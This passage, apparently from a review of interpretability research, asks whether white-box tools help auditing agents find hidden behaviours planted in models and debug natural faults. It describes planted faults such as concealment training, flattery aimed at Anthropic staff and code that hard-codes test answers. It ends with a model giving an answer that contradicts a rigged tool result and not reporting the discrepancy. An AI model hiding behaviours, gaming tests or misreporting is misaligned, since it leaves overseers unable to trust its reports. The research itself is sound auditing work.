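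The five white-box tools averaged 46.9% on the easiest models, but their results varied. Steering towards honesty scored about 11 points below chat alone on these models, so the other four must have averaged about 51%. Activation oracles and a second form of steering were the strongest white-box tools, each beating chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The logit lens and SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model. The best black-box tool outperformed all five, reaching 86.6% on the easiest models.

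The researchers had refined their tools on a set of models that included six of those 14 easiest targets. They disclosed this, and it was a sensible way to avoid running thousands of full investigations for every design change. However, all the tools may look somewhat better on these targets than they would on unfamiliar ones.

### When SAE features helped

In one of Sheshadri and colleagues' case studies, SAEs look impressive only if the other tools' results are left out. The target model expressed scepticism about regulating AI, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. It had learned this behaviour from documents and had received the weaker form of concealment training. An agent that asks general questions could easily talk to it for a long time without seeing anything unusual.

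The agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with SAE features. The features concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of governmental systems, which gave the agent a topic to ask about. It then questioned the model about AI policy in ordinary conversation until it found that the model was biased against regulation of AI specifically.

| Tool added to chat | Runs that identified the behaviour |
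|---|---|
| None | 1 of 16 |
| SAE features | 8 of 16 |
| Activation oracle | 14 of 16 |
| Each of two black-box tools | 15 of 16 |

With SAEs, the behaviour was found in 8 runs, compared with 1 using chat alone. That gain of 44 percentage points is hard to attribute to chance. But a team choosing between tools would compare SAEs with the best alternative, which led to the behaviour being found in seven more runs than SAEs did. A developer with access only to an interface could also have used the black-box tools, provided the interface supported them.

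The researchers chose this case because a tool had made a difference, and they had used this target, among others, to refine their tools. SAEs helped little across the benchmark. The case shows that a list of features can help an investigation succeed when it has no leads, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens.

In their other case study, the target gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through chat alone, and none of the white-box tools helped. One black-box tool generated text resembling the target's training conversations, in which users claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the target treated people from different companies. With this tool, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the demonstration-trained one.

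### Why useful evidence can fail to help

Sheshadri and colleagues first tested their tools without an agent, by having a model judge whether a tool's output contained information about the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test did not make the agent more successful. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and attribute it to three causes.

First, agents often don't use a tool enough, or use it badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered one black-box method, the agent never tried it. Agents who had to operate this method themselves succeeded only about 15% of the time on behaviours that its automated version reliably revealed. Agents using another method tended to choose inputs that produced what the model would probably have said anyway. People using an unfamiliar tool might well make the same mistakes.

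Another cause is distraction. Petri, an automated tester, holds many conversations with a model and ranks them by how concerning or bizarre they are. Agents given its transcripts identified the habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents with chat alone. But they identified a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. In half of these runs, they spent their questions on ideas from Petri that were unrelated to the planted fault, such as self-preservation. Steering models towards honesty caused a similar problem because it made them admit to misconduct they hadn't committed.

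Finally, agents can have the right evidence and still fail to form the right hypothesis. One target wrote code that returned the expected answers to specific tests without solving the problem. SAEs showed a closely related feature, labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agents responded with general questions about puzzles and coding and never checked for the cheating. Agents also misread black-box evidence. Petri's summaries plainly described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and agents mistook this for flattery.

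The gap makes standalone tests of a tool less informative. A probe that scores 0.94 on detection, or an autoencoder that reconstructs most of an activation, might still not help an investigator. Part of the gap may be due to the investigator, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to need less help. But a better agent would also learn more from ordinary chat, so white-box tools wouldn't necessarily become more useful by comparison.

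### Faults that stay out of the output

Black-box tools can work only if the fault influences something the model writes. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested this limit by comparing models before and after fine-tuning. They gave each pair of models 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users and looked for systematic differences in the answers. One method had a language model describe and group the differences. The other passed the answers through a third model with an SAE and looked for features that were more common in one model's answers. Both methods need only the outputs, so the study did not compare black-box with white-box access.

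The plain language model and the SAE method were about equally accurate. When the fine-tuned model gave risky financial advice, both found that it promoted harmful actions. The plain language model described the advice as unethical or dangerous, while the SAE method described it as presented as a simplified or overconfident solution. Only the plain language model reported that answers had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68. SAEs were better at identifying particular tokens and formatting.

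Neither method found the fault in another model, which researchers had trained to assume that its user was female. Both detected that its answers had become shorter and less detailed, a side effect of the training. When Kempf and colleagues reviewed the outputs, they found that the assumption had never appeared in the text. Few of the prompts were likely to elicit it. They reasonably suggest that access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption, but they didn't test this, and better-chosen prompts might also have worked.

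### Traces left by the planting

Planted faults may be unusually easy to read from activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts, giving bad medical advice or hiding a secret word. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text and computed

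δ_j = average of (h_j, fine-tuned − h_j, original)

where h_j is the activation at the jth token, in a middle layer. They did this only for the first five tokens of each passage. The passages had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, so one might expect the differences to average out to nothing much. Instead, the average difference often carried the subject of the fine-tuning.

To interpret the difference, the researchers converted it into tokens and also used it to steer the model while it answered unrelated requests. One model had acquired a love of cats from training only on sequences of numbers. Its difference converted into the tokens "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included a "cozy cat coffee".

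An agent with this information and five exchanges with the models identified at least the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of them, compared with 39% for the best agent without it, which had 50 exchanges. For many of the models, though, identifying the broad subject only meant naming something like "cake baking", not the false facts about it. The agent with the information gave a description detailed enough to earn at least four marks out of five for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the best agent without it.

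To find out why the traces were there, the team replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation that lay along δ with the original model's value. This made predictions worse on the fine-tuning data but better on ordinary text for two of the three models tested. The traces therefore look like overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its errors by shifting its predictions towards baking on all text, whatever the subject.

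Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. Mixing unrelated text into the narrow fine-tuning data also weakened the traces greatly. When the data contained equal amounts of each, the agents on average no longer identified even the broad subject of the fine-tuning. In some models, however, the mixing also weakened the planted false beliefs.

The insurer fine-tuned its summariser on a narrow set of examples, so the model might well carry such a trace. But the trace would probably point to insurance letters and accidents, which the engineer already knows about, rather than to the habit of adding dates. The method is more promising for someone who receives a fine-tuned model from a stranger and has a copy of the original.

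Planted faults can offer black-box tools the same shortcuts as white-box tools, so the modest results of white-box tools on AuditBench should not necessarily be marked down further. The best black-box tool on AuditBench was particularly effective on models that had learned from documents, apparently because it elicited text in a similar format. The users from Anthropic in the earlier case study also reflected the training data. A fault that emerged gradually from varied training might leave fewer clues for either kind of tool.

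### One behaviour, many ways to plant it

Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the planting method matters. They built 61 models, each with one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military topics. They planted the quirks in several ways and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried to read the quirks with activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens that corrects for differences between layers.

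The results varied greatly even when the behaviour was equally strong. The most realistic method planted quirks by altering some of the data in the developer's own training process, at a stage where the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. These quirks were usually among the hardest to read with oracles and steering. Quirks learned by imitating another model's answers were often even harder to read.

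| How the model acquired its quirk | Average accuracy with activation oracles |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Altered data in the developer's own training stage | 10.8% |
| Imitating a model trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
| Imitating a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Imitating a model trained on pairs of answers | 5.6% |

Activation oracles could look useful or nearly useless depending on which of these methods was used to build the benchmark. The ranking of methods also varied across quirks and between the two base models. Shuffling the training examples made little difference, so the variation isn't just noise. Rewriting the training data for the submarine quirk did make a difference, even though the behaviour stayed equally common.

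These results also give only mixed support to the advice to mix in unrelated text. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing substantially reduced accuracy in two, increased it in two and barely changed it in four. Minder and colleagues had found a consistent reduction. The studies differ in their models, quirks and measures, and Szablewski and colleagues also matched the strength of the behaviour, so it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement. Benchmark designers can't assume that mixing in unrelated text makes a test harder.

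The tools generally did best when they could compare the faulty model with its original. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model can make this comparison, but the developer of a new frontier model often has no version without the fault. Szablewski and colleagues used models with only about a billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. Still, their findings are a good reason to distrust any ranking of tools based on one type of planted fault.

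### Damaged models and faint faults

Fine-tuning can also damage a model in ways unrelated to the intended fault. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule when deciding, for example, whether to buy a car. The training data consisted of single-word answers, and one of the models could no longer give any reason for its decision when asked. Questioning such a model will fail, so a white-box tool will look better by comparison than it would on a deployed model, which would normally be able to answer.

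Damage to a model can also make white-box tools less effective. When Wang, Bau and Wallace retrained 80 of these models by a gentler method, the logit lens improved most on those whose general ability had recovered most. Among 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the logit lens also worked better on those with greater general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Researchers therefore can't correct for artificial faults by lowering all white-box results by a fixed amount.

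Other planted faults are too weak to test a tool fairly. *AuditBench* includes a second set of targets built on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of them against criteria fixed in advance. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model. Seven of the 13 passed. This doesn't overturn the main AuditBench results, which come from larger Llama models that all showed their behaviours more than the same model without that training. But an investigator may miss a fault because the target seldom displays it, not because the tool is inadequate.

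Wang, Bau and Wallace also built a more realistic set of faults. They trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to give biased answers to medical questions: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or giving lower doses to Asian patients. The training specified only the answers, so any explanation the model wrote came from its original abilities. They then ran an auditing agent three times on each of 163 models. The agent began with ten answers that displayed the bias, which makes the task closer to debugging than a search with no leads would be. It could question the model and use some of its limited turns for honesty steering, SAE features or the Jacobian lens.

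All three white-box tools helped the agent find the racial bias, but steering lowered the agent's score on the age bias by 0.21 on a five-point scale. When the agent had no white-box tools, it did better on models whose written reasoning more often openly used the patient's race, age or sex to justify the biased answer, with a correlation of 0.79. An engineer who suspects a bias like these should therefore read a good sample of the model's written reasoning before examining its activations.

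## Tests on faults that arose on their own

When a fault arose on its own, researchers have no known cause to check a tool's diagnosis against. They can first establish the cause themselves, usually with a counterfactual test, or skip that step and measure whether a repair works.

### A misread function

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, an automated pipeline that finds unexpected behaviour in a model and runs counterfactual tests to explain it. In one case, the prompt asked Gemma 3, an open-weight Google model with 27 billion parameters, to explain a 50-line animation script. The script included a function called `randomNum(max, min)`, which computes `Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min`. For `randomNum(10, 2)`, it draws a random number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by 10, rounds down to a whole number from 0 to 9, and adds 2, so the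 result is between 2 and 11. Gemma said it was between 2 and 9, and misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses.

An investigator agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b` and changed nothing else. The mistake then appeared in 1 of 30 responses. Further tests narrowed down the cause.

| Change to the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename both parameters `a` and `b` | 3% |
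| Rename only `max` | 17% |
| Rename only `min` | 7% |
| Rename them `upper` and `lower` | 57% |
| Rename them `range` and `offset` | 20% |
| Remove the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% |
| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 43% |

The two names together account for most of the mistake. They apparently lead Gemma to predict numbers from min to max, even after it has done the arithmetic correctly. An engineer could largely prevent the mistake by renaming one parameter, without knowing anything about Gemma's activations.

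The agent's written explanation is less reliable than its measurements. The agent dismissed the idea that Gemma was reluctant to point out a bug, even though asking Gemma for bugs halved the error rate. Karvonen and colleagues expect many such explanations to be partly wrong, so they score predictions only against measured outcomes.

### From cases to a prediction test

CHIVE first samples 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 then screens the responses for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them, and writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behaviour in a single response. To explain the behaviour, an agent then runs 10 to 15 experiments, each with an edited prompt and 30 new responses. Another model answers the same yes-or-no question about every response, so the behaviour's rate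 can be compared across experiments. Finally, a judge model scores how well the experiments support the explanation, and the pipeline discards weak cases. A complete investigation costs about $1 to $2 in Claude fees, plus the cost of running the model under study.

Each investigation yields up to four claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. True claims come from edits that changed the rate by at least 50 points, and false claims from edits that changed it by 15 or less. The false claims are plausible because the investigator agent had chosen to test those edits. The researchers removed claims whose cause was vague, whose result they could not reproduce, or whose edit changed several things at once, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

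These thresholds favour common faults with one dominant cause. Deleting the line from the insurer's form cut the invented dates by 26 percentage points. CHIVE would have left this case out, because the drop is too small to label as true the claim that the line caused the invented dates, and too large to label it as false.

In the main test, Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It did this with the transcript alone, and again with up to five calls to one white-box tool. With the activation oracle, it could ask questions about the activations in a chosen passage. With the natural language autoencoder, it received descriptions of the activations at up to 32 tokens per call. With the SAE, it received the labels of the 15 most active features at each of up to 32 tokens.

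The researchers scored the estimates with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose two true claims get estimates of 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones get 0.6 and 0.2. The true claim ranks higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so a predictor whose estimates are all too low can still score well.

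### No uplift from reading activations

None of the tools improved on the transcript. The researchers repeated the test with two other models as predictors.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
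| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

Gemini did significantly worse with the autoencoder and the SAE, so extra information about a model's internals can do harm.

The researchers checked whether they had used the tools badly. When they varied the number of calls and the number of tokens per call, Opus's AUROC changed by between −0.012 and +0.004 compared with the transcript alone, and every 95% interval included zero. For short conversations, they also gave the predictor the autoencoder's description of every token at once. They revised the instructions by hand, then had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool. They also repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and on all 4,433 Gemma claims from before the filtering. The tools did not improve predictions in any of these tests.

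The autoencoder's descriptions changed the predictor's yes-or-no answer on 16% of true claims and 10% of false ones, usually to "no effect". The predictor's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

Karvonen and colleagues looked for the reason in the autoencoder's descriptions. Each claim links something in the prompt to a behaviour, and the tools' outputs almost always mentioned both. But the descriptions given to the predictor explicitly stated the link for only three of 479 true claims (0.6%). Searching the descriptions of every token raised this to 1.2%. Weaker hints were more common, appearing for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Adding these hints to the estimates based on the transcript raised the AUROC by only 0.001, so they mostly repeated information already in the transcript.

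In earlier runs, the same tool helped in some cases and misled in others. In one case where it helped, a user asked for a small model to power a chatbot, and Gemma recommended MiniLM, which cannot generate text. The claim being tested was that adding a requirement to answer in natural language would change this recommendation. The autoencoder's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from those that don't. The predictor lowered its estimate that the claim was true from 50% to 25%, which was the right direction because adding the requirement had no effect.

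In another case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on the video site Twitch. The user had not named a channel, and Gemma filled in "xqc", the default value for a different tool in the prompt. Changing that default stopped Gemma from filling in the name. The descriptions of Gemma's activations at this point mentioned famous streamers. The predictor attributed the choice to xqc's fame and lowered its estimate that the default mattered from 56% to 32%. Gemma's activations may well have contained the idea of a famous streamer, but that wasn't why it chose the name.

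The same kinds of tools have helped with some planted faults. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that narrow training often adds a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, so an investigator can spot it as an anomaly. The cause of a natural fault is usually already in the prompt. For example, `max` would not stand out in the activations of a model reading a function with a parameter called `max`.

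### How far the null result reaches

An engineer who can rerun a model doesn't need to predict what an edit will do, since CHIVE can run a series of edits for about two dollars. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this, but they intend the task as a stand-in for questions that no prompt edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it had silently recognised a test. If a tool adds nothing when researchers can check the answer, they have less reason to trust it when they can't. Still, the result doesn't rule out such uses, because a tool could be poor at linking a word to a mistake but good at detecting that a model has silently recognised a test.

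The predictor also had read-only access to the model. Changing the prompt would have meant running the experiment, and changing activations would have come close to it, so the researchers excluded steering and activation patching. The null result therefore applies only to tools that read activations. It also concerns only the choice between suspected causes, since the researchers tested the use of tools to suggest causes separately.

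Switching on Qwen3-8B's written reasoning didn't change the result. The AUROC from the transcript alone was higher, at 0.87, perhaps because the reasoning helped the predictor. But written reasoning can be misleading too. When the model had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and the reason given in its written reasoning was the show's popularity. After the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

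Training on CHIVE's results was more useful than the tools. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour, and it then predicted the effects of new edits about as well as Opus 4.8 did from the transcript. A different model trained on the same claims about Qwen did equally well, so there is no sign that Qwen's predictions depended on privileged access to its own internals. When the researchers instead trained Qwen to write explanations of its behaviour, the explanations were often confident, specific and wrong. These explanations helped weak predictors but made the strongest ones less accurate.

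### Tracing a wrong word to the prompt

Attribution might supply the link that was missing from the activation descriptions, because it estimates how much each part of the prompt contributed to an output. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, applied it to failures on ordinary benchmarks. They asked why a model preferred a wrong token to a right one, and started from the difference between the two tokens' scores:

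Δℓ = ℓ(wrong) − ℓ(right)

A method called layer-wise relevance propagation divides this difference among the activations in the layer below, then repeats the division down to the input tokens. The sign of a token's share shows whether the token favoured the wrong output (positive) or the right one (negative).

In one case, a user asked for a Japanese travel itinerary in Shakespearean style, without commas. After "In the land of thy golden halls", Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, wrote a comma when "and" would have followed the instruction. The attribution showed that the word "commas" in the instruction had not counted against the comma, though it clearly had in the larger Qwen3-4B.

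The method requires a single token where the answer went wrong and a replacement that leads the model to a correct answer. Most failures had no such pair.

| Benchmark | Failures collected | Share with a usable pair |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, following instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2, tasks for agents | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH, mathematical problems | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus, writing code | 270 | 19.6% |

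About 196 of the 926 failures, or 21%, were usable under a deliberately strict criterion. A looser one would have admitted more cases but made the comparison less clean. In most of the usable cases from IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, attribution to the input tokens was enough to reveal a sign of the failure. Usually, the model had given too little weight to a relevant part of the prompt. Many of the MATH failures remained unexplained even after the researchers traced the contributions through the layers. In one, the model output the digit 0 rather than 1 while computing a power, and the attribution did not reveal how the calculation had gone wrong.

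Tan and colleagues also tested the attributions by masking the highest-ranked tokens. Masking about two tokens on average was enough to stop the model preferring the wrong output. This is much better evidence than a plausible heatmap, but masking doesn't guarantee a good answer, and an engineer can't always remove the masked words from the prompt. The method looks most promising for long prompts, such as the GAIA2 inputs, which averaged more than 12,000 tokens, because a short list of likely causes would give the engineer far less to test.

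The study doesn't measure uplift, however, because the researchers knew the right answer when they examined each heatmap, and nobody attempted the same diagnoses without one. Anyone who sees a comma in an answer to a prompt that forbids commas can guess without a heatmap that the model neglected the instruction. Giving attribution scores to CHIVE's predictor would be useful, since Karvonen and colleagues tested only tools that describe activations. They suggest that finding the causal link may require tracing the computation through the model's weights.

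### A repair without an explanation

A repair can succeed even when its developers can't explain the fault. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied a web agent that tried to use page elements that did not exist. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and had to choose each action from a list of those available on the page. When it had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't on the list, when it could have clicked "Shop". Across 300 tasks on live websites, 32.6% of the agent's 2,071 actions were not on the list.

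A probe that read the last token of the prompt, before the agent had written anything, predicted these inventions with an AUROC of 0.80. The researchers then trained another probe at the point where the agent starts to name an element, and steered the model along that probe's direction. At the best setting, steering fixed 85.4% of the faulty actions and broke 7.0% of the valid ones.

Aghzal and colleagues also tried to find the parts of the model responsible for the faulty actions. In a language model, attention heads move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers process each token separately. They tried dozens of ways of strengthening some of these parts and weakening others. The best combination fixed 8.9% of faulty actions and broke 2.4% of valid ones.

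Applied to all 2,071 actions, of which about 675 were faulty and 1,396 valid, these rates would give the following results.

| Repair | Faulty actions fixed | Valid actions broken | Faulty actions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 675 (32.6%) |
| Best edit to the model's parts | 60 | 34 | 649 (31.3%) |
| Steering at strength 20 | 510 | 43 | 208 (10.0%) |
| Steering at strength 40 | 576 | 98 | 197 (9.5%) |
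| Steering at strength 40, after a change of format | 392 | 98 | 381 (18.4%) |

Steering at strength 40 would reduce the fault rate by more than two-thirds, but half of the remaining faults would be new ones caused by the steering. Strength 20 would leave almost as few faults and break fewer than half as many valid actions, so it may be the better choice if breaking a valid action does more harm than leaving an existing fault. The range of useful strengths is narrow, since steering broke 30.2% of valid actions at strength 60 and nearly all of them at 80.

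From the percentages, the steering test appears to have included only about 41 faulty actions, and steering fixed 35 of them. A 95% interval for the fix rate runs from about 72% to 93%. The setting was the best of 30 combinations of position, layer and strength, so the true rate may be somewhat lower. The table also treats each action separately, but a real agent that chooses a different action will reach a different page.

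For the last row, the researchers presented the available actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a structured data format. The same steering direction then fixed only 58.1% of faulty actions and still broke 7.0% of valid ones. (The table assumes that the agent makes the mistake equally often in both formats.) The direction evidently depends partly on how the list looks, so a team that relied on this repair would have to test it again after any edit to the prompt, even one that seemed cosmetic.

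The researchers' other tools gave only a partial explanation. The logit lens showed that the later layers favoured words such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore", which suggests that the agent chose a general plan without checking whether the page allowed it. Activation patching showed that the list of actions influenced the choice, but not which property of the list was responsible. The SAE features that best separated faulty from valid actions were mostly associated with unrelated words.

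Counterfactual tests were also hard to carry out. When the researchers removed the valid action the agent had chosen, the agent invented an element in only 38% of cases. By the next step, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered runs only 28% of the time, and the two runs were often on different pages. An engineer can compare single steps this way, but whole runs soon diverge too much to compare.

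The study doesn't show that steering is the best repair, because Aghzal and colleagues did not compare it with checking the agent's actions with code. An invented action is by definition not on the list, so a few lines of code could detect every one after the agent writes it. The code could reject the action and ask the agent to try again, or switch on steering for the second attempt only. Either option would leave valid actions alone.

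### Removing artefacts from older image generators

Researchers were using the internals of image generators to repair them years before chatbots became common. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) studied generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator that learns by trying to fool a second network. Some of the generated images had visible artefacts. For each of the 512 units in one layer, the researchers displayed the ten images that activated it most. In about ten minutes, a person could use these images to identify 20 units associated with artefacts.

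Bau and colleagues then set those 20 units to zero and measured the effect with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower distance means the statistics are more alike.

| Units switched off | Fréchet Inception Distance | Share of ratings preferring the edited image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.16 | Not applicable |
| 20 chosen at random | 43.17 | 49.9% |
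| 20 linked to artefacts | 27.14 | 72.4% |

The comparison with random units rules out that switching off any 20 would have helped. This is good evidence that a person can use a view of a model's internals to repair it quickly and effectively. However, the researchers measured the improvement on images that strongly activated the faulty units, so the scores don't measure how often the repair spoiled images that were already good. Each network also produced only one type of scene, such as living rooms or churches, whereas a modern generator has to handle almost any request.

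Newer methods can suppress artefacts without first finding the units that cause them. *DIAMOND* (2026) makes local corrections while a diffusion model or a similar generator produces the image, and requires no retraining.

### White stop signs and blue strawberries

Current image generators often fail to produce an unusual colour when the prompt requests one. FLUX.1, an open-weight diffusion model, usually draws a red stop sign when asked for a white one. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traced this fault with transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts a layer's output from that layer's input instead of reconstructing one activation. This lets researchers estimate how much each earlier feature contributed to a later one, and draw the contributions as a graph.

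The graph for a feature that responds to red areas of an image showed that features on the words "stop sign" increased the red feature's activation, while features for the requested colour reduced it. The "stop sign" features often had the stronger effect. The researchers suppressed the red feature, both alone and together with three other features. They tested each of eight prompts with 30 random starting points, and one person judged the images without knowing how the researchers had produced them.

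| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Red feature and three often active with it | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| Red feature and three chosen from the graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

Looking inside the model clearly helped, but it's less clear that the graph was necessary. A simple count of which features tend to be active together led to nearly as many correct colours, and the 5.4-point difference was not statistically significant. The graph-based repair did destroy fewer objects. It destroyed an object in roughly 33 images, 30 of them from a single prompt, "a blue strawberry on a white plate". The strawberry was destroyed every time, perhaps because its red colour is part of what makes it recognisable. On the other seven prompts, the repair destroyed an object in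 only about 3 of 210 images.

Mazur and colleagues repeated the comparison on two other models, using a language model that can read images to judge the results. Where the original model had drawn the usual colour, the graph-based repair produced the requested one in 81.9% of cases on a second version of FLUX.1 and 65.7% on Stable Diffusion 3.5, compared with 62.7% and 41.4% for the simpler selection. However, the graph-based repair destroyed the object in a third of images on Stable Diffusion.

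The comparison included only requests for unusual colours. The repair suppresses features that are presumably needed to draw an ordinary red stop sign, so a product would have to switch it on for some prompts and off for others. Building one graph also takes up to about 40 minutes on a high-end graphics processor, and the researchers inspected roughly 2,000 features while exploring. That effort makes more sense for a fault that affects many users than for a single bad picture.

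### Where a fault shows and where a repair works

In AxBench, probes detected concepts well but steered poorly. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Where to Look Is Not How to Fix*, found a similar mismatch in diffusion models. For unusual combinations such as a blue pizza, they measured how far the model's internal representation of the whole phrase differed from the one predicted from its parts. This score predicted which prompts would produce the wrong attribute before image generation began, with an AUROC of 0.89.

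Wu and Summa tried to repair the fault by training small add-ons that make the representation of a phrase such as "blue pizza" more like that of a common combination. The representations did become more regular, but the images showed no improvement on the seven prompts that allowed a colour measurement. On another six prompts, changing the representation reduced the share of the object with the right colour by 6.8 percentage points. Intervening later, when the model applies the words to the image, increased it by 2.7 points.

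They also compared sites within the part of the model that removes noise. Increasing the influence of the colour word had no detectable effect at the site where the fault was easiest to read. At a later site it raised the share by 0.6 points in one model and 0.8 in the other, but neither gain was significant after the researchers corrected for the number of sites tested. This is weak evidence for intervening at the later site. But attempts at the most readable sites failed, which gives engineers good reason to choose where to intervene by measuring changes in the images.

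Repairs to a model's internals also have to work better than simply trying again. *LEDGE* (2026) tested a system in which one model describes what is wrong with an image and another edits it. The system repaired 226 of 1,324 failures, or 17%. Using the same generic instruction for every image repaired 246. On a sample of 600 images, regenerating each failure once from new random noise repaired 16%. Tailoring the description to the fault therefore had almost no benefit in this test. But the same editor repaired 512 failures when given ideal instructions, so an accurate diagnosis would have helped.

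Retrying a prompt can be enough to get a correct image. The three hardest prompts in Mazur and colleagues' comparison produced the right colour 16.7% of the time on average. A prompt with that success rate has a 60% chance of producing at least one correct image in five attempts, and an 84% chance in ten. Someone still has to pick out the correct image, and retrying won't help with a prompt that never works.

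Counting errors are harder to repair. Even with ideal instructions, the editor in *LEDGE* fixed only 19% of them, and generating the image again worked equally well. *One Rewrite to Fix Them All?* (2026) describes a system that rewrites prompts according to the type of error. It attributes most of the system's remaining failures to limits of the image generator, typically in counting several objects, drawing rare poses and writing long text. Better prompts were not enough to fix these faults, so they would be a more demanding test of white-box repair than the colour of a stop sign.

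## Case reports from AI developers

Engineers at the laboratories that build the largest models have the fullest access to them, so if white-box tools help anyone debug a model, they should help these engineers. Anthropic and OpenAI have published several accounts of using such tools on their own models. A case report can show that a tool played a part in a real investigation and that the conclusion survived a separate check, but it can't show uplift because it includes no matched investigation without the tool.

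### English questions, Russian answers

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian or Arabic, without being asked to. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their natural language autoencoder on five such conversations, each with a switch to a different language, and counted how often its descriptions of the activations mentioned each language. The descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the model started writing in it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The rarity of other languages matters because the autoencoder often invents details, and random inventions would have included those languages too.

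In the Russian conversation, the descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker writing in English. The user's message mentioned vodka, a possible trigger, but "Russian" appeared in the descriptions before the word "vodka" did, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne.

The team then asked what training could make a model look for a user's "real" language. They suspected fine-tuning examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. A model can do better on such examples by detecting faint traces of the original language in the prompt. The team later found training data like this.

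This is the most convincing diagnosis among the published cases, because anyone with access to the data can inspect the faulty pairs without trusting the autoencoder. It doesn't quite prove that the pairs caused the problem. Anthropic's summary refers to training data "that caused this", but according to the paper, the data only corroborated the hypothesis. To establish the cause, the team would have to retrain the model without the pairs and count the wrong-language replies. Neither account gives such a count, so the case is evidence about diagnosis but not about repair.

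A script that compares the language of each prompt with that of its response would flag the pairs without using activations, along with some legitimate translation exercises. But someone would have to suspect the data before writing the script, and the researchers say the autoencoder led them to suspect it.

### Two wrong turns in arithmetic

In Anthropic's automated tests, Opus 4.6 also sometimes ignored what a tool returned. In one test, the user asked the model to run code to solve a simple arithmetic problem with the answer 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model replied 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

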